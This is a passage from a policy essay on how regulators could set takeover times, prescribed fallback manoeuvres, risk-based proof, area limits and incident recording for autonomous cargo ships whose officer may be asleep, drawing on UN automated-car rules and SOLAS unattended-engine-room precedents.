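The car may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or brakes, and the manufacturer declares which failures count as severe. Some exception of this kind is unavoidable, but a shipowner could exclude most of the dangerous cases from the test by declaring a long list of failures severe. For a ship, each exception should require either an independent backup or someone on the bridge wherever that failure would be dangerous.

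Carmakers have to demonstrate all this to an independent technical service, which also tests the car on a track and on public roads. An equivalent test on a ship would disable a sensor or computer while a safety crew stands by with orders not to respond. The tester should choose the fault and the conditions, because the owner would prefer a calm day with no traffic.

An owner can also gain time by making the ship call the crew earlier, but this leads to more calls and more false alarms. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that IMO is considering standards to reduce the number of bridge alerts, because experts link the constant alarms to fatigue and accidents. Owners should therefore meet a long minimum takeover time mainly through better sensors and backups.

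### A prescribed behaviour

The United Nations regulation also prescribes much of what the car does. While waiting for the driver, the car may slow down but shouldn't stop unless the situation requires it. During the minimum risk manoeuvre, it must switch on its hazard lights and should brake gently. The system still chooses where to stop, but it must pick the area that reduces the risk most under the circumstances.

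SOLAS has the opposite default for engines. The U.S. Coast Guard circular *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1984) reproduces the SOLAS rules for periodically unattended engine rooms. Under these rules, an alarm must sound if the bridge loses remote control of the engine. The propeller must also keep its preset speed and direction of thrust until someone takes control, unless the Administration considers this impracticable.

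A prescribed manoeuvre is easy to test, since the ship either makes it or doesn't. No single manoeuvre suits all waters, so the regulator could approve a different one for each part of the route. Prescribing the manoeuvre matters most for uncrewed ships, because nobody can correct what the ship does if the link is down.

Requiring a ship to show a common signal while it waits for its crew to take over is safer than prescribing a manoeuvre. Like a car's hazard lights, the signal would warn others nearby whatever the ship does next. The IMO would have to add this signal to COLREG.

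### A goal with proof

Unattended engine rooms are the closest maritime precedent for this approach. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) was voluntary, and the SOLAS rules in the U.S. Coast Guard circular took effect in 1984. These rules set a broad goal that the ship must be as safe in all sailing conditions as one with people in the engine room. The owner has to give the Administration documentary evidence that the ship is fit to sail with its engine room unattended.

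Detailed requirements support the goal. The alarm must reach at least one engineer's cabin and switch to a standby power supply if its normal supply fails. On a ship that normally runs on one generator, another must start automatically if that one fails and provide enough power for propulsion and steering.

One of the rules on flooding set a similar requirement decades before SINTEF Ocean's condition. Designers have to place the controls of certain valves so that the crew has adequate time to operate them when water enters the engine room, including the time the crew is likely to need to reach them. This amounts to comparing T_DL with T_MR for one hazard, without a fixed number of minutes.

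The rule on the engineers' alarm is weaker. This alarm must sound if nobody attends to a fault locally within a "limited time", but the rule doesn't define that time, so two ships could comply with very different delays. A rule for bridges should at least require the owner to state a specific time and test it.

Crews also need a routine for leaving their posts. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* has a checklist for this that includes making a complete round of the engine room, setting the emergency generator to automatic, checking for isolated alarms and telling the bridge. A similar list for officers going to bed could cover the link to shore, the cabin alarm and the next person the system will call.

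SOLAS offers two legal routes for a new design. An Administration can exempt a ship with novel features from several chapters if the rules would seriously impede research, but this exemption doesn't cover Chapter V, which requires a watch alarm. Under the broader second route, according to Overheid.nl's text, the Administration can accept a different arrangement if a trial or other evidence convinces it that the arrangement is at least as effective. Orzechowski argues that authorisation by exception isn't transparent or consistent enough, so these routes are better for early ships than for a whole industry.

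The proof is only as good as its assumptions. In Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, written for the MEGURI2040 safety assessment, experts score each hazard on logarithmic scales and add the scores:

risk index = frequency index + severity index

On the example scales, an accident that kills several people has a severity index of 4. If it happens once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships, its frequency index is 3, so the risk index is 7. An owner who assumes it happens a tenth as often gets a risk index of 6, which may be low enough to avoid an expensive safeguard. Because there is no published record of how often officers fail to answer a takeover alarm, an owner could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a regulator would struggle to spot the error. Unannounced drills are the best check on such assumptions.

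### How RBAT would treat a takeover

EMSA's risk-based assessment tool, RBAT, rates risk by how bad the worst outcome would be and how effective the ship's safeguards are, instead of estimating that frequency. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) explains that the reason is that many failures on autonomous ships will come from software, and their probability is inherently hard to predict.

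The worst outcome is the one that would follow if a hazard were present. For instance, a ship that loses its steering close to shore is assumed to run aground unless a safeguard works. An owner therefore couldn't get a better rating by arguing that the ship is out of control for only 30 minutes a year.

A takeover would count as a safeguard, or "mitigation layer", if it could return the ship to normal operation or put it into a fallback state. Like a second fallback, it has to be independent of whatever caused the failure. The crew also has to know that something is wrong, and RBAT distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. The table applies these definitions to four failures.

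| Failure | Takeover by the officer on board | Takeover by a remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| The navigation software crashes and an alarm sounds | Counts, if the officer has enough time | Counts, if the link and controls don't depend on the crashed computer |
| The ship loses all power | Counts for little until power returns, even if the alarm has a battery | Probably doesn't count, because the link may also be down |
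| The system that passes on all commands fails | Counts only if the officer can bypass it | Doesn't count |
| The cameras miss a boat and no alarm sounds | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless the operator happens to be watching and can see the boat |

A sleeping officer and a remote operator may therefore count as two safeguards, one or none, depending on what fails. The same applies when software is the backup for a person. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes an imaginary collision in which a remote operator sees the danger, but the link drops before the ship changes course. The ship switches to autonomous operation as designed, but its sensor system fails to classify the obstacle in time. The crew of the other vessel, who expected the autonomous ship to follow COLREG, have no time to get clear.

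RBAT is well suited to takeovers because it is stricter than a risk matrix about safeguards that exist mainly on paper. But a ship that wakes its officer every week could get the same rating as one that does so once a year. A regulator would still need to count how often the officer is called, because each takeover could fail.

### Limits on where the bridge may be empty

The United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems allows them to operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate traffic in opposite directions. It limits a car that can only stop in its own lane to 60 km/h. To go faster, the car must be able to change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Likewise, a ship that can only stop and drift should be allowed to operate with an empty bridge in fewer areas than one that can hold position or sail to an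 anchorage.

Other regulators sort operations by place too. Orzechowski notes that the EU's drone categories depend on where a drone will fly, the associated risk and the drone's level of automation. Similarly, according to Bureau Veritas' *Reducing the Risk of Propulsion Loss* (2017), a ship's loss of propulsion rarely becomes life-threatening in uncongested waters, but the risk is critical in traffic lanes, at port entrances or near a coast in heavy weather.

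This kind of limit is the easiest of the five to enforce. An inspector can compare the ship's track with the log of when the officer was on the bridge, without evaluating any software. An officer could log in and then leave the bridge, so the ship should also record activity there, as the watch alarm already does.

A rule that allows an empty bridge only in areas marked on a chart doesn't account for changing conditions. Within an hour, a fishing fleet or a fog bank can make a permitted area unsafe for a ship with no one on the bridge. The rule should therefore also set limits for traffic and visibility, and require that the officer be called before conditions reach them.

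### One ship in open sea and in a strait

Suppose an owner applies for approval of a cargo ship with one officer aboard and one remote operator who watches only this ship. The navigation software fails without warning while the officer is asleep below. A separate autopilot holds the course and speed, and a separate alarm calls both people at once. The officer needs 20 minutes to take over, the time Rødseth and colleagues allow for a sleeping crew. The operator needs two minutes. All the figures in this example except the 20 minutes are invented.

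In open sea, the ship is making 18 knots, and the nearest vessel is 18 nautical miles ahead and approaching at the same speed. They will meet in 30 minutes. If the crew needs five minutes to decide and manoeuvre, T_DL is 25 minutes, so the officer will be ready with five minutes to spare even if the link to shore is down.

Small boats are a bigger problem. The ship would reach a stationary boat 7.5 miles ahead in 25 minutes, which is just enough time for the officer to wake up, take over and turn. If the radar can't detect such boats until they are closer, it isn't safe to leave the bridge empty and rely on the officer alone. While the link works, the operator needs only seven minutes in total, or 2.1 miles. If the link fails, the ship should wake the officer immediately. Slowing to nine knots as well would reduce the distance the officer needs from 7.5 miles to 3.75.

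In the strait, the ship is travelling at 12 knots, and another vessel two miles away is closing at 24 knots, so they will meet in five minutes. Deciding and turning take two minutes, so T_DL is three minutes. The operator would be ready with one minute to spare, but the officer would be 17 minutes late. If the fault that stopped the software also cut the link, nobody could take over in time.

| Tool | What it would demand in open sea | What it would demand in the strait |
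|---|---|---|
| Cap on response time | The officer is ready within 20 minutes in unannounced night drills | Someone is ready within three minutes with the link cut, so the officer must be awake and at or near the controls |
| Minimum time alone | At least 20 minutes, which the ship meets with 25 | At least 20 minutes, which the ship fails with three |
| Prescribed behaviour | Hold course, show a signal, and slow down after 10 minutes without a response | Slow to six knots and follow the channel, using a backup system |
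| Goal with proof | Evidence that the ship is as safe as one with an officer on watch, including its detection of small boats | The same evidence, which the owner probably can't produce with the officer asleep |
| Limit on where | An empty bridge only in good visibility, with 25 minutes of clear water ahead | An officer on the bridge before the ship enters |

The cap is the tool most likely to mislead here. If the regulator set it at 20 minutes everywhere, the ship would comply in the strait, even though it is plainly unsafe there. Either the minimum time or the limit on where the bridge may be empty would be enough to identify the problem, and the limit is simpler to check. The cap is still useful for testing whether the officer's 20-minute figure is accurate.

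Leaving the bridge empty in the strait is unsafe even with a remote operator and a working link. The operator would have only one minute to spare, so a short distraction could make them late.

The ship also has to wake the officer early enough before the strait. If it needs 12 minutes and 1.8 miles to stop from 18 knots, it should call the officer at least 7.8 miles before the entrance. The officer then has 20 minutes to take over while the ship covers six miles, which leaves 1.8 miles to stop in if nobody comes. The owner should choose in advance where the ship will wait, clear of the traffic lanes.

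### Data for setting the limits

The 20 minutes in this example is a rough estimate, so a regulator who wrote it into law now might set the window too short or too long. To get a better estimate, the regulator would need owners to report every takeover and every drill, including those that went well.

Lane-keeping cars already record much of what a ship would need. The United Nations regulation requires a recorder that logs each transition demand and its reason, each driver takeover, and any severe failure or minimum risk manoeuvre. Each entry includes the software version and a timestamp accurate to one second. A note in the regulation mentions a proposal to store 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, compared with the MASS Code's 30 days.

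Ships would need additional fields, because the officer may start in bed:

- when the fault began, when the system detected it and when the alarm sounded
- when the officer acknowledged the alarm, reached the bridge, accepted control and gave the first order
- whether the officer had been asleep, and for how long
- the ship's speed, position, visibility and nearby traffic, with the T_DL that the system had calculated
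- the state of the link, and which other ships the remote operator was handling
- which fallback the ship entered, and whether it worked

Owners should also report how many hours the bridge was empty in each type of water. Without those hours, regulators couldn't tell whether 10 late responses came from a careless fleet or a very large one. Their reports also need to include false alarms and unanswered calls, since leaving out the unanswered calls would make the average response look faster than it is.

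Measuring rare failures takes many drills. To be 95% confident that fewer than one response in 100 is late, an owner needs about 300 drills with no late responses, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If one response is late, the number rises to about 470. One ship with a monthly drill would take 25 years to run 300 drills, but a fleet of 25 ships could run them in one year. This assumes that the ships and crews are similar and the drills are independent, so a regulator shouldn't treat 300 calls to the same few officers as equivalent to 300 independent drills.

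Drills held in daylight, with the officer dressed and waiting, would reveal little about how quickly the officer could take over at three in the morning. Night drills interrupt sleep, though, so the owner has to allow time for recovery and can't hold them very often. Pooling results across owners would help make up for the small number of drills. SOLAS already provides for part of this. When an Administration accepts an equivalent arrangement, it has to send IMO a report on any trials, which IMO circulates to other governments.

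Crews and owners will be more willing to report a late response if the reports aren't mainly meant to assign blame. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, agreed that the car recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety, although others could use the data to settle liability. A maritime database could publish response times without naming ships, while accident investigators kept access to the full records.
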